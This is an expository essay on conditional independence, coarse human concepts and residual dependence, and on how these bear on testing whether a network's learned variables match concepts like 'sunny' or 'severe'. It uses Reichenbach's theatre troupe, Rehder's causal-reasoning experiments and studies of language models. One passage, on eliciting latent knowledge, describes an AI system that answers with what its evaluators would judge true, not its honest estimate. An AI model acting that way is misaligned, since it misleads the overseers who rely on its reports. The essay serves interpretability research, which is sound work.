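# Approximate conditional independence in coarse-grained models, and what it means for testing whether learned representations match human concepts

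## Conditional independence, coarse variables and learned representations

Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. Statisticians and philosophers of science use this idea mostly to reason about causes. When two things vary together and neither causes the other, they look for a common cause. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to neural networks, where it might help settle whether a quantity that a network computes internally is the same as a human concept, such as temperature or illness. But human concepts are coarse, and conditioning on a coarse quantity seldom makes other quantities exactly independent. How much a test based on conditional independence can show therefore depends on how much dependence remains after conditioning on the human concept itself.

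### The theatre troupe

The standard example comes from Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956). In a small theatre troupe, the leading lady occasionally falls seriously ill (event L), and so does the leading man (M). They tend to fall ill on the same nights because they usually eat together and sometimes share tainted food (T). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not.

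On a tainted night, both actors fall ill with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and on a clean night with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Averaged over the two kinds of night, the probability that both fall ill is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073. This is about two and a half times the 0.17² = 0.0289 we would get if the illnesses were independent, since each actor falls ill with overall probability 0.17. Learning only that the leading lady is ill raises the probability that the leading man is ill from 0.17 to 0.43.

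Someone who already knows about the food should not raise it at all. That was built into the arithmetic, which multiplied the two actors' probabilities within each kind of night:

P(L and M | T) = P(L | T) × P(M | T), and likewise for nights without T.

In Reichenbach's terminology, the state of the food *screens off* one illness from the other. In general, C screens off A from B when A and B are independent given each value of C. This is a relation between probabilities, so it doesn't tell us what happened on a particular night. When both actors are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is 0.877, so the food was fine on roughly one such night in eight.

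### Independencies as missing arrows

A *Bayes net* is a diagram that records such facts for many variables at once. Arrows run between the variables, never in a loop, and the variables with arrows into X are the parents of X. The diagram goes with a rule: the probability of any complete state of affairs is the product, over all variables, of each one's probability given its parents. The troupe's net has an arrow from T to L and another from T to M, so the rule reads

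P(T, L, M) = P(T) × P(L | T) × P(M | T).

Every distribution over three variables satisfies a longer formula whose last factor is P(M | L, T). The net omits L from that factor, and the missing arrow between the actors represents this omission. A Bayes net constrains a distribution only through its missing arrows, because an arrow that is present permits a dependence but doesn't require one. As Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents*, a distribution in which all the variables are independent satisfies every possible graph over them.

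Independencies also do not fully determine the directions of the arrows. A chain from L through T to M, the same chain reversed, and the troupe's fork all imply the same single independence, so testing independencies alone cannot distinguish them. Two arrows that meet at one variable imply a different pattern, because conditioning on that variable can create dependence rather than remove it. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and writes down whether they match. The coins are independent, but anyone who has read the note can work out one coin from the other.

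### Measuring dependence in bits

Exact independence either holds or fails, so describing approximate independence requires a measure of dependence. The usual one is mutual information, which comes from information theory. *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) defines the information gained from learning that an event of probability p has occurred as log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin landing heads gives one bit, and an event with probability 1/8 gives three bits. The *entropy* H(X) is the average of this quantity over the values of X, and it measures how uncertain X is. The entropy of the leading man's health is 0.658 bits. Knowing the state of the food lowers this to 0.494 bits on average. The *mutual information* between the food and his health is the difference, about 0.16 bits.

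Mutual information has a second form, which is the more useful one here. The *KL divergence* of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average, under P, of log₂(P/Q). It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. The mutual information of two variables equals the KL divergence of their true joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent. For the two actors the sum has four terms:

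| Who is ill | True probability | Probability if independent | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.073 | 0.0289 | +0.0976 |
| Leading lady only | 0.097 | 0.1411 | −0.0524 |
| Leading man only | 0.097 | 0.1411 | −0.0524 |
| Neither | 0.733 | 0.6889 | +0.0656 |

The total is about 0.058 bits. According to Scarlett's notes, the KL divergence is the number of extra bits per record, on average, that someone uses when they compress data that follow P with a code designed for Q. A stage manager who logs the actors' health in a code that assumes independence therefore uses about six extra bits every hundred nights.

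*Conditional mutual information* repeats the calculation within each value of a third variable and averages the results:

I(A; B | C) = average of log₂ [ P(a, b | c) / ( P(a | c) × P(b | c) ) ].

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by P(c) turns the top into P(a, b, c), the true distribution of all three variables, and the bottom into P(c) × P(a | c) × P(b | c), the product for a Bayes net with no arrow between A and B. So conditional mutual information is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one that keeps the distribution of C and each variable's link to C, but makes A and B independent given C. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves that it is zero exactly when A and B are conditionally independent given C. It is zero for the troupe. For the two coins it is one bit given whether they match, though their plain mutual information is zero.

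Any amount above zero is the *residual dependence*, the dependence between A and B that C does not account for. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error of any approximate Bayes net in the same way, as the KL divergence of the true distribution from the product of the net's conditional distributions.

### Coarse variables

The troupe's food is either tainted or not. In real food, the number, strain and distribution of bacteria vary, and "tainted" covers a great many such states. *Coarse-graining* means replacing fine-grained variables with a function of them that discards detail, such as a sum, an average or a category. Swaroop, Elmoznino and Sridhar, in *Learning macro variables using Auto encoders*, use the example of temperature, which averages the kinetic energies of an object's particles. They ask that a good coarse variable be simpler than what it summarises, share mutual information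 with it, and have a simple relation to other coarse variables. The last condition is hard to meet. A stove's temperature has a simple relation to the pain of touching it only because the individual particles hardly matter once the average is known.

People have words for very few of the countless possible coarse variables. A coarse variable that people use and name, such as temperature or "severely ill", is a *human-level variable*. Why people use these variables and not others is partly a question for psychology. Shin and Gerstenberg, in *Learning what matters*, propose that people build causal models suited to the task at hand and abstract away the rest. In one experiment, participants had to work out which objects of various shapes and colours switched on a machine.

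Coarse-graining can lose information but cannot add it. For any function f, the mutual information between f(X) and another variable Y is at most that between X and Y. Losing detail is harmless if the detail is unrelated to the other variables of interest, but if it affected two of them, the coarse variable no longer accounts for all the dependence between them.

### Looking for a concept inside a network

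A neural network computes its output in stages, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, but nobody assigns meanings to the activations. The way they come to encode the input is the network's *learned representation*.

One reason to look inside a network is that training based on its behaviour alone may not make it honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a report of measurements. The developers can check its answers about temperature or rainfall, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly. An honest system would answer with its own best estimate of the sunshine, but the system might instead give whatever answer its human evaluators would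 judge true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. If the network's activations contain an estimate of the sunshine, developers would want to find it and read it directly.

Researchers usually use a *probe*, a small model that predicts a human label from the activations. In the simplest case, a researcher records the activations for many inputs that people have labelled "sunny" or "not sunny", then fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. The weighted sum is a *candidate variable*, a function of the network's activations that the researcher is testing as a match for a human concept. Predictions from activations can be fairly accurate. Neuroscience News'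 *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality* describes work in which patterns in the activations of large models distinguished improbable events from impossible ones with 85% accuracy.

A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that a network represents a concept, because a powerful probe can compute the concept itself. Goedecke, a blogger, argues that a clever enough probe can extract almost any concept, present or not, and compares this to a code in which all the information is in the encoding scheme and none is in the message. Researchers therefore keep probes simple, and they intervene on the network by raising or lowering the relevant pattern to see whether the output changes as it should. The computer scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* (2024) says we can talk of meaning only if the internal structure plays a causal role, connected to some inputs and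 outputs and not to others. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) provides a formal method that uses interventions on internal states to test whether a causal model that people can understand faithfully describes the network.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Steering the feature for one concept increased that concept in the output but also significantly shifted unrelated concepts, whether or not the concepts had been strongly correlated in the autoencoders' training data.

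### Recognising a concept by its independencies

Conditional independence provides a different way to check whether a learned variable matches a human concept. If people believe that two weather instruments' readings are independent given sunshine, then the readings should also be independent given a candidate variable that really represents sunshine. This check is appealing because it does not rely on human labels, which can contain the evaluator's mistakes.

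Suppose, for example, that it is sunny half the time, and that three instruments each report whether it is sunny, with independent errors and a 0.9 probability of being correct. The evaluator labels each case by majority vote. A probe fitted to these labels will favour a variable that copies the vote, which matches them perfectly, over one that tracks the sunshine, which matches them only 97% of the time. Conditional independence favours the variable that tracks the sunshine. Any two instruments share 0.32 bits of mutual information, which falls to zero given the sunshine but only to about 0.013 bits given the vote. Some dependence remains given the vote because, if the vote is "sunny" and one instrument dissented, the other two must both have reported "sunny".

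Independence cannot be the only criterion. A variable that copied the first instrument's reading would also screen it off from the second, since nothing remains to be learned about a reading one already has. Commenters on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a research proposal on the forum LessWrong, raised the related objection that judging a representation only by the independencies it produces does not penalize it for using a hundred nearly redundant dimensions where one would do. To address this, Wentworth and Lorell also require that one can work out the variable from each part of the world alone, and they call a variable that meets both requirements a natural latent. Other commenters doubted that there is a single right set of concepts to find, because cultures and academic fields differ so much in theirs.

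But the more immediate difficulty is that human concepts may satisfy conditional independence only approximately, while formal work often assumes that it holds exactly. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that hidden concepts can be recovered from data under certain conditions, including that the concepts are independent given the class of thing observed. In their example, "wings" and "feathers" are related but become independent given "bird". This is not quite true of actual birds. A kiwi has tiny wings and shaggy, hair-like feathers, so someone who learns only that a bird has tiny wings has learned a little about its plumage. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion to Wentworth and Lorell's theory, acknowledges that dogs, too, might not be exactly independent of one another given a summary of what dogs are like in general.

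"Sunny" has this defect too, because it covers both a cloudless noon and a hazy afternoon. A light sensor and a thermometer will both tend to read higher at the cloudless noon, so their readings remain correlated among sunny days. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia cautions against expecting a coarsened common cause to screen off its effects. If "sunny" leaves more than 0.013 bits of dependence between instruments like these, a test that ranks variables only by how little dependence they leave could place a copy of the evaluator's vote above the concept it was meant to find. It could also place a finer measure of brightness above both, although that is not what people mean by "sunny" either.

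## Writing down the independencies people believe in

A test of whether a network's variable matches a human concept starts from something people believe about that concept. Suppose a paediatrician says that the height of a child's fever and the spread of the rash both depend on how severe the measles is, and that neither affects the other. If a network trained on patient records contains a variable that matches her "severe", fever and rash should be roughly independent given that variable. But her remark is too vague to test as it stands, because "severe" might be a yes-or-no judgement, a grade from one to four or a point on a continuum, and the remark could be true at one of these levels of detail and false at another. She also might not reason as though the remark were true when asked about particular children.

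### Graphs, probabilities and labels

The quickest way to write the belief down precisely is to have the doctor draw a causal graph, here with one arrow from severity to fever and another from severity to rash. We can then list the independencies the graph implies by using the *Markov condition*. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of every other variable except those it affects, directly or indirectly. The doctor's graph implies one independence, between fever and rash given severity, because she drew no arrow between those two.

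People who draw graphs may not mean much by the arrows they leave out. In their survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) note that it is unclear whether people realize that leaving out an arrow is a much stronger claim than drawing one. They describe an experiment in which participants interacted with a system of three yes-or-no variables for 100 rounds, then both stated probabilities and drew a graph. The stated probabilities predicted participants' choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the stated probabilities. Graphs that researchers reconstruct from people's words depend on who does the reconstructing. When two assistants independently turned written explanations of inflation into graphs, they produced the same graph 51% of the time. If one assistant's graph contained an indirect effect, the other's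 matched it only 21% of the time.

Asking for probabilities directly assumes less about how people think. To check the doctor's claim for severe cases, we ask how likely an extensive rash is in a child with severe measles and a high fever, and then in one with severe measles but no high fever. If she gives the same answer twice, her judgements agree with her graph. Another two questions cover the mild cases. This method becomes impractical for a whole system, since fully describing ten yes-or-no variables takes 1,023 probabilities. Ambuehl and colleagues also warn that asking about every possible link may suggest links the person had never considered. A reasonable compromise is to take the list of independencies from the graph and check each one with paired questions.

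If clinicians have marked severity, fever and rash in a few thousand records, we can calculate the conditional mutual information between fever and rash given severity without interviewing anyone. However, this measures dependence among the labels, and the labelling can create dependence. If a clinician never saw the child and decides on "severe" by reading about the fever and the rash, the label is an effect of both. Conditioning on such a label can make fever and rash dependent even where the disease does not, as with the note about the two coins.

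### Believed, judged and actual independence

These methods measure different things, so they can give different answers without any of them being wrong. A graph shows *believed* independence, which holds within the doctor's model of the disease. Her paired answers show *judged* independence, which holds if she treats the two signs as unrelated when she assesses particular cases. *Actual* independence holds if the signs are unrelated among children with measles, and the records are evidence of this to the extent that their labels are reliable.

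People's judgements can fit a causal model more closely than the data do. *Transitive reasoning distorts induction in causal chains* reports two experiments in which participants saw data where A made B more likely and B made C more likely, but A and C were independent. With yes-or-no events, this pattern is impossible if the Markov condition holds for the chain from A through B to C. Despite the data, reasoning through B distorted participants' judgements of how A and C were related.

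Philosophers disagree about such cases. According to Mayrhofer and Waldmann's *Agents and causes*, Cartwright argued that our causal knowledge is full of violations of the Markov condition, whereas Hausman and Woodward held that adding hidden variables resolves her examples. The dispute makes little difference to someone running a test, because the doctor's claim covers only the variables she named, and the independence she stated fails among those whether or not there is a hidden variable.

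### When people contradict a graph they have learned

The clearest evidence that people's judgements do not always match their beliefs comes from experiments that give participants the causal graph. Rehder (2016), in *Beyond Markov*, taught 96 undergraduates a causal story about an economy, a weather system or a society. In one version, low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. Small deficits then cause high job mobility, and high savings cause low income taxes. The students studied a diagram of these links, took a quiz on it and kept a printed copy beside them. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how probable one feature of an economy was given others. To limit the influence of prior knowledge of economics, Rehder varied which values caused which and each variable's position in the graph.

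According to the graph, once we know that interest rates are low, the trade deficit gives no further information about savings. But students who had learned a graph of this shape rated one of the two effects about 15 points more probable when the other was present than when it was absent. An earlier study by Rehder and Waldmann found a gap of about 18 points. We can convert such gaps into bits if we assume that the two effects are equally probable. Ratings of 85 and 70, for instance, then imply about 0.015 bits of dependence when the common cause is present. That is slightly more than the 0.013 bits that remained between the weather instruments given the evaluator's majority vote.

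The other half of the students learned the graph with its arrows reversed, so that two unconnected variables were separate causes of one effect. They rated one cause about 10 points more probable when the other was present, although the causes are independent in this graph when nothing is known about the effect.

Rehder designed the experiment to separate two explanations. In the *leaky gate* model, knowing the common cause should block information from passing between its effects, but some gets through. In the *dual prototype* model, people overestimate the probability of two states, one with every variable present and one with every variable absent. Both models start from the correct distribution and add a bonus to the log-probability of certain states. The leaky gate model adds the bonus for each connected trio of variables that agree, while the dual prototype model adds it only if all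 five variables agree.

Students treated job mobility and income taxes, which lie at opposite ends of the graph, as dependent to about the same degree whether they knew one of the variables in between or all three. This favours the dual prototype model over the leaky gate model, which predicts that each additional known variable blocks more information, so that students who know the interest rate, the deficit and the savings should see almost no connection between the two ends. The dual prototype model also fitted the ratings best. On the AIC, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, it scored 75.4 for the common cause graph, against 90.0 for the correct distribution and 92.0 for the leaky gate model. For the reversed graph, the scores were 63.4, 77.1 and 70.8.

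*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) tests a possible explanation, proposed earlier by Rehder and Davis, for why people favour those two states. They suggested that people estimate probabilities by imagining a short series of possible states, starting with one that looks consistent with all the causal links. The estimates would be correct if people imagined enough states, but with only a dozen or so, the starting point still influences them. The bias should therefore disappear when no state is consistent with every link. Rehder taught 112 students a graph in which X causes two variables, each of which affects Z. When all four links were positive, the average violation was 9.6 points. When one of the links into Z was preventive instead, the violation was only about 2.5 points in size and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The explanation predicted this disappearance in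 advance, which is better evidence for it than the model fits are. With a preventive link, the models with and without a biased starting point differed by only 0.3 on the AIC.

Another possibility is that people have a richer graph in mind than the one they learned. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of jogging, which improves fitness and reduces weight. Someone who knows how much a person jogs might still take that person's fitness as a sign of weight loss, because cycling also affects both. They also describe experiments by Park and Sloman (2013), in which participants considered, for example, wearing sunglasses and wearing long sleeves as two consequences of living in Africa. When a single mechanism such as strong sunlight explained both consequences, learning that one was absent lowered the rated probability of the other from 75.8 to 66.5. When the mechanisms differed, for example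 because the sleeves protected against malaria, the rating fell only from 75.1 to 72.0. If we again assume that the two consequences are equally probable, these drops correspond to about 0.010 bits of dependence in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

Rehder objects that a shared mechanism cannot explain why people link the separate causes of a common effect. The survey concludes that no explanation is widely accepted as covering all the findings. Someone interviewing a doctor should still respond differently depending on which explanation applies. If the doctor is thinking of a further common cause, such as the child's age, her graph doesn't match her belief and she should add that cause. If she is drawn to cases in which everything goes together, the graph may be right and her numbers wrong. So when her paired answers differ, the interviewer's obvious next question is what else could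 make both signs more likely.

People do sometimes reason as the graph requires. In another experiment in the survey, about two thirds of participants consistently picked the correct one of two causal models when the choice depended on recognizing that fixing the middle variable of a chain makes its two ends independent. These participants had plenty of data and money at stake, and the variables were abstract. Violations are more common when the links are probabilistic, the variables come from real life and people must reason within a graph rather than choose between graphs. An interview with a doctor is much closer to these conditions. *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning* (Rehder, 2014) reports violations in all five of its experiments, and some came from careful thinking, so haste is not the main problem.

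### Language models on the same tasks

It would be convenient to ask a language model which independencies people believe in. Several studies have compared language models with 48 undergraduates whom Rehder and Waldmann had questioned about two independent causes of one effect. In one of the stories they used, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, 2025) put the same questions to four models. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro linked the two causes even more strongly than the students did. Claude 3 Opus came closest to treating them as independent, and GPT-4o linked them slightly in the opposite direction.

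Newer models mostly treat the causes as independent. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, tested more than 20 models and counted a violation whenever the state of one cause changed the stated probability of the other by more than 0.05. Eight models violated independence when they had to answer immediately, while OpenAI's o3 showed no violation. Step-by-step reasoning reduced most violations but made some worse. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, also replaced the variable names with random strings and added irrelevant text to the questions. Violations became more common with the added text but remained rarer than among the students, who had answered only the original questions.

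The same study compared how far people and models *explain away*, which means lowering the probability of one cause after learning that another was present and could have produced the effect. The students did this only weakly, with a difference of about 0.1 in probability, and most models did it much more. To find out why, Dettki and colleagues fitted each set of answers with the formula

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂,

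where C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the probability that the effect occurs with neither. Most language models' answers implied strong causes and a small b, so that the stated causes accounted for nearly everything. The students' answers left more room for causes that nobody had mentioned. This may partly reflect the instructions, which did not say whether to consider such causes.

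A language model's answers are therefore a poor substitute for the doctor's. If the model treats the stated graph as complete, it returns the independencies that the graph implies. Its output is then useful for checking the list but is weak evidence of how people judge cases. These studies also used only graphs with a common effect, so they do not show whether the models would treat fever and rash as independent given severity, their common cause.

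### How much detail people keep

The level of detail in a causal belief depends partly on what the person needs it for. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, propose that people prefer simpler causal models but give up simplicity when it would cost them useful information. Suppose C describes a cause in full, Ĉ is a coarser description and E is the effect. They measure the information lost as

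loss = I(C; E) − I(Ĉ; E),

where each term is the mutual information we would find if an experimenter set the cause rather than merely observing it.

In the first experiment, 450 adults each read about a fictional insect, mushroom or rock. In the insect version, larvae developed blue wings 1% of the time in a cold tank and 70% in a warm, dry one. In a warm, humid tank, the figure was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the group. Participants rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary, including that a warm tank causes blue wings and that a warm, humid tank does. Leaving out the humidity loses no information in the first group, 0.01 bits in the second and 0.06 bits in the third. The share of participants who rated the shorter claim above the more detailed one fell from 36% to 21% to 10% across the three groups. In a second experiment with larger losses, the share fell more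 steeply, from 39% with no loss to 10% at 0.04 bits and 2% at 0.11 bits.

Because Ĉ is a function of C, this loss, the difference between the two mutual informations, equals I(C; E | Ĉ), the dependence that remains between wing colour and humidity once we know whether the tank was warm. When the loss was 0.01 bits, participants on average rated the short and detailed claims about equally, so they accepted a dependence of that size for a simpler description. If humidity also affected the insects' size, then size and wing colour could still be dependent among insects from warm tanks.

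How much detail people will give up also depends on the decision they face. In the fourth experiment, participants stocked a pharmacy with headache medicines. One ingredient came in two types, the weaker of which helped 70% of patients. When the manager wanted any medicine that helped at least 50%, both types qualified, and participants rated the claim about the ingredient in general about as highly as the claim about its stronger type. When the threshold was 80%, only the stronger type qualified, and participants preferred the more specific claim. More people failed the comprehension checks (408) than passed them (372), but the overall pattern was similar with everyone included. In the sixth experiment, 202 people played a game in which they bought either a short or a detailed note card summarising the strength of various remedies. They were less willing to buy the detailed card when it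 cost 20 gold coins more, and more willing when the short card would lose more information. Another version of the game reproduced the effect of price but not of information loss.

People's preferred level of detail is an unreliable guide to independence. A doctor who treats severe and critical cases the same way has no practical reason to distinguish them, but the difference may affect both fever and rash, which could leave the two symptoms dependent within the merged category. Under Kinney and Lombrozo's theory, a variable is safe to drop only if the smaller graph still satisfies the Markov condition. Their experiments measured which descriptions people preferred and did not test whether people check that condition.

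### What to record

Before looking at the network, the tester should write down each believed independence with its source, its level of detail and how firmly people hold it. An invented record for the paediatrician might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fever and rash are independent given severity |
| Level of detail | Severity is mild or severe; fever is above or below 39°C; rash is on the face only or has spread |
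| Source | One paediatrician's graph, followed by paired questions |
| Rated chance that the rash has spread, severe cases | 85 with high fever, 80 without |
| Rated chance that the rash has spread, mild cases | 30 with high fever, 28 without |
| Other common causes she named | The child's age |
| Firmness | Expects it to hold roughly; would not expect it across age groups |

The differences between the paired ratings give a first indication of how firmly the doctor holds the independence claim, and it helps to ask a second doctor, or the same one on another day. The differences show whether she treats the claim as exact, but the actual dependence has to come from data or a calculation. If a candidate variable later leaves fever and rash slightly dependent, the tester can check whether the doctor's own category of "severe" leaves a similar dependence in the records before concluding that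 the network is at fault. Fixing the level of detail in advance also matters because a tester who can move the line between mild and severe after seeing the results may well find a place where the candidate passes.

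## Estimating the correlation left by a common cause described too coarsely

Measles varies continuously in severity, so the cases a paediatrician labels "severe" still differ in how severe they are. Fever and rash can therefore remain correlated among severe cases, even if exact severity would account for all of the correlation. This is the simplest source of residual dependence, and we can estimate its size in advance if we know roughly how much severity varies within the category and how strongly each sign responds to it.

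### Deriving the residual

Let Z be the exact severity, A the fever, B the rash and C the category, which is a function of Z. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Let a(Z) be the average fever among children whose severity is exactly Z, and b(Z) their average rash.

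A child's fever can differ from the category average for two reasons. It may be unusual for a child of that exact severity, which contributes A − a(Z), and the severity itself may be unusual for the category. The rash splits up in the same way. When we multiply the two deviations and average over the category, the cross terms vanish, because A − a(Z) and B − b(Z) each average to zero at every value of Z. The result is the *law of total covariance*:

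Cov(A, B | C) = average over C of Cov(A, B | Z) + Cov( a(Z), b(Z) | C ).

If Z screens off A from B, the first term is zero, and the residual is the covariance within the category between the means of A and B given Z. If both means are linear in Z, with slopes α and β, the residual equals αβ × Var(Z | C).

Covariance therefore remains only if both means vary within the category. If average fever were the same throughout the severe category, the covariance would be zero however much the rash varied. But zero covariance does not guarantee independence. If fever rose steadily across the category while the rash was worst at both ends, the positive and negative contributions could cancel, leaving the two signs uncorrelated but still dependent. Conditional mutual information would detect this dependence.

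### From two categories to ten

Suppose that Z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that A and B are each Z plus their own independent noise, also with variance 1. Then A and B have variance 2 and covariance 1, so their correlation is 0.50. Within any group of cases where Z has variance v, the covariance is v and each variance is v + 1, which gives

correlation within the group = v / (v + 1).

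Now suppose the doctor records only whether Z is above or below zero. Within either half, the mean of Z² is still 1 and the mean of Z is ±√(2/π), or about ±0.80. The variance of Z is therefore 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363, and the remaining correlation is 0.363/1.363 ≈ 0.27. Knowing the sign of Z removes slightly less than half of the original correlation.

With five equally common grades, the boundaries are at about −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84. The variance of Z is 0.021 in the middle grade, 0.028 in the two next to it, and 0.219 in the two outer ones, which include the long tails of the distribution. The average is 0.103. Dividing the average covariance by the average variance gives a pooled correlation of 0.103/1.103 = 0.09, but the correlation is 0.18 in the outer grades and less than 0.03 in the others. A doctor who uses the top grade to mean "severe" would therefore find a correlation of about twice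 the pooled value among her severe cases.

| Equally common categories | Average variance of Z within a category | Pooled correlation of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing known) | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.207 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.103 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.04 |

The dependence falls from 0.21 bits when nothing is known about the common cause to 0.057 bits given two categories and roughly 0.01 bits given five. The five-category figure is about as large as the 0.013 bits that remained between the weather instruments given a copy of the evaluator's vote. A human concept with five grades can therefore leave about as much dependence as a variable that represents the wrong thing.

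The statistician William Cochran obtained the same proportions in 1968 while studying bias in comparisons between groups of different ages, such as smokers and non-smokers. Sorting people into age bands and comparing only within bands removes part of this bias. For a normally distributed variable with a linear effect, and bands containing equal numbers of people, two bands remove about 64% of the bias and five remove about 90%. The covariance of A and B in the example above falls by the same proportions, from 1 to 0.363 and then to 0.103.

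To see why they agree, suppose that one group's values of Z are all higher by a small amount δ. Before sorting, the group means differ by δ. Within a band they differ by approximately δ × Var(Z | band), so the average variance within bands is the share of the bias that remains, and it also determines the leftover covariance. The correlation falls by less than the covariance because narrowing the range of Z also reduces the variances of A and B. It falls by 47% with two bands and 81% with five.

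Cochran's result is often cited as a reason to stop at five bands, which is sensible if a tenth of the original bias is acceptable. But a correlation of 0.09 is easy to detect in a few thousand records, so a test for exact independence would usually reject a five-grade version of the variable that causes both signs.

### When the residual is small enough to ignore

How much Z varies within a category, compared with the noise in A and B, matters more than the number of categories. If the noise has variance 10 instead of 1, the correlation is 0.09 before conditioning on the five grades and 0.01 after. If the noise has variance 0.1, the correlation is 0.91 before and 0.51 after. So a coarse concept that seems adequate when doctors judge fever by touching a forehead may leave an obvious correlation once they use thermometers.

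The remaining correlation also depends on where the doctor draws the lines. "Severe" usually means a small minority of cases. If the line separates the sickest 5% from everyone else, the pooled correlation is 0.44, hardly less than the 0.50 with no category. The correlation among the severe cases is only 0.12, but the other 95% range from trivially to fairly seriously ill. So the claim that fever and rash are independent given severity could be nearly right for the cases the doctor calls severe and badly wrong for the rest.

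Some states of a common cause can be merged without leaving any correlation between its effects. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) showed that the coarsest function of patients' characteristics that makes those characteristics independent of whether the patients received a treatment is the *propensity score*, the probability of treatment given the characteristics. If we replace treatment with "high fever" and the characteristics with severity, the score becomes the probability of a high fever at each severity. The doctor can merge severities that have the same probability of a high fever, even if they produce very different rashes, and a high fever will still be independent of the rash within the merged category. Similarly, the theatre troupe's "tainted" covers many bacterial states, but if every tainted meal gave the leading lady the same 0.8 probability of falling ill, the strain and number of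 bacteria would add no dependence between her illness and the leading man's, whatever they did to him.

### A second common cause that nobody named

The paediatrician's record also listed the child's age as a cause of both signs. Leaving out age is also coarse-graining, because severity is only part of the full common cause. The law of total covariance still applies if Z stands for severity and age together.

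Suppose Z in the worked example combines two independent and equally important causes, X and Y, each with variance 1, so that Z = (X + Y)/√2. The correlation of A and B is again 0.50. If we know X exactly and nothing about Y, half of the variance of Z remains, and the remaining correlation is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. Knowing only whether Z is above or below zero leaves less, 0.27. Knowing only whether X and Y are each above or below their averages also leaves 0.27, so coarse information about both causes removes more of the correlation than exact information about one.

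Refining the named cause has little effect in this situation. The correlation is 0.41 given which half of the distribution X lies in, 0.36 given which fifth, and 0.33 given X's exact value. A tester who can grade the cases more finely can therefore tell the two problems apart. The residual correlation should keep shrinking towards zero if the original category was just too coarse, but should level off above zero if a common cause is missing.

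The same holds for yes-or-no causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if two events have two distinct common causes, we should expect each of the four combinations of those causes to screen them off, but not either cause alone. In Papineau's (1988) causal-graph version of the requirement, no uncontrolled source may feed into both effects. This is much less demanding than listing everything that affects fever or rash. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025), Papineau notes that omitting a cause of only one of the variables does no harm, and that practical causal inference would be impossible otherwise. His example of a damaging omission is social class, which might cause both anxiety and high blood pressure and so make it look as though one caused the other.

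### Must a finer description always restore independence?

So far we have assumed that some exact variable Z screens off A from B. Philosophers disagree about whether such a variable always exists. If there is none in a given case, some of the dependence that remains given a human concept is not due to the concept's coarseness, and no refinement of the concept would remove it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, we can embed any classical probability model in a larger, finer-grained one that contains a common cause for every correlation, if "common cause" is defined purely in terms of probabilities. No observed correlation could therefore refute the common cause principle unless we also restrict what counts as a cause. *The Common Cause Principle* (Arntzenius 1993) shows how easily the probabilistic requirement can be met in a deterministic world. We can sort the possible earlier states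 of the world into four sets, according to whether they lead to both events, only the first, only the second or neither. Within each set the outcome is fixed, so no correlation remains. But the states in a set may have nothing else in common, and a variable built this way only records in advance which of the two events will happen. The dispute is about whether a description that we have independent reason to call a cause will also remove the correlation.

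Nancy Cartwright's chemical factory, an example quoted in Glymour's *Rabbit Hunting* (1999), is the best-known case against this. A city buys a chemical for treating sewage from one of two suppliers. The cheaper supplier uses a genuinely random process that succeeds on 80% of days and emits a pollutant whenever it succeeds. Given that this factory is operating, the probability of both the chemical and the pollutant is 0.8, whereas independence would require 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the chemical is present, the pollutant is certain to be present too, so the residual dependence is 0.72 bits. By stipulation, no finer fact about the factory settles in advance whether the process will succeed.

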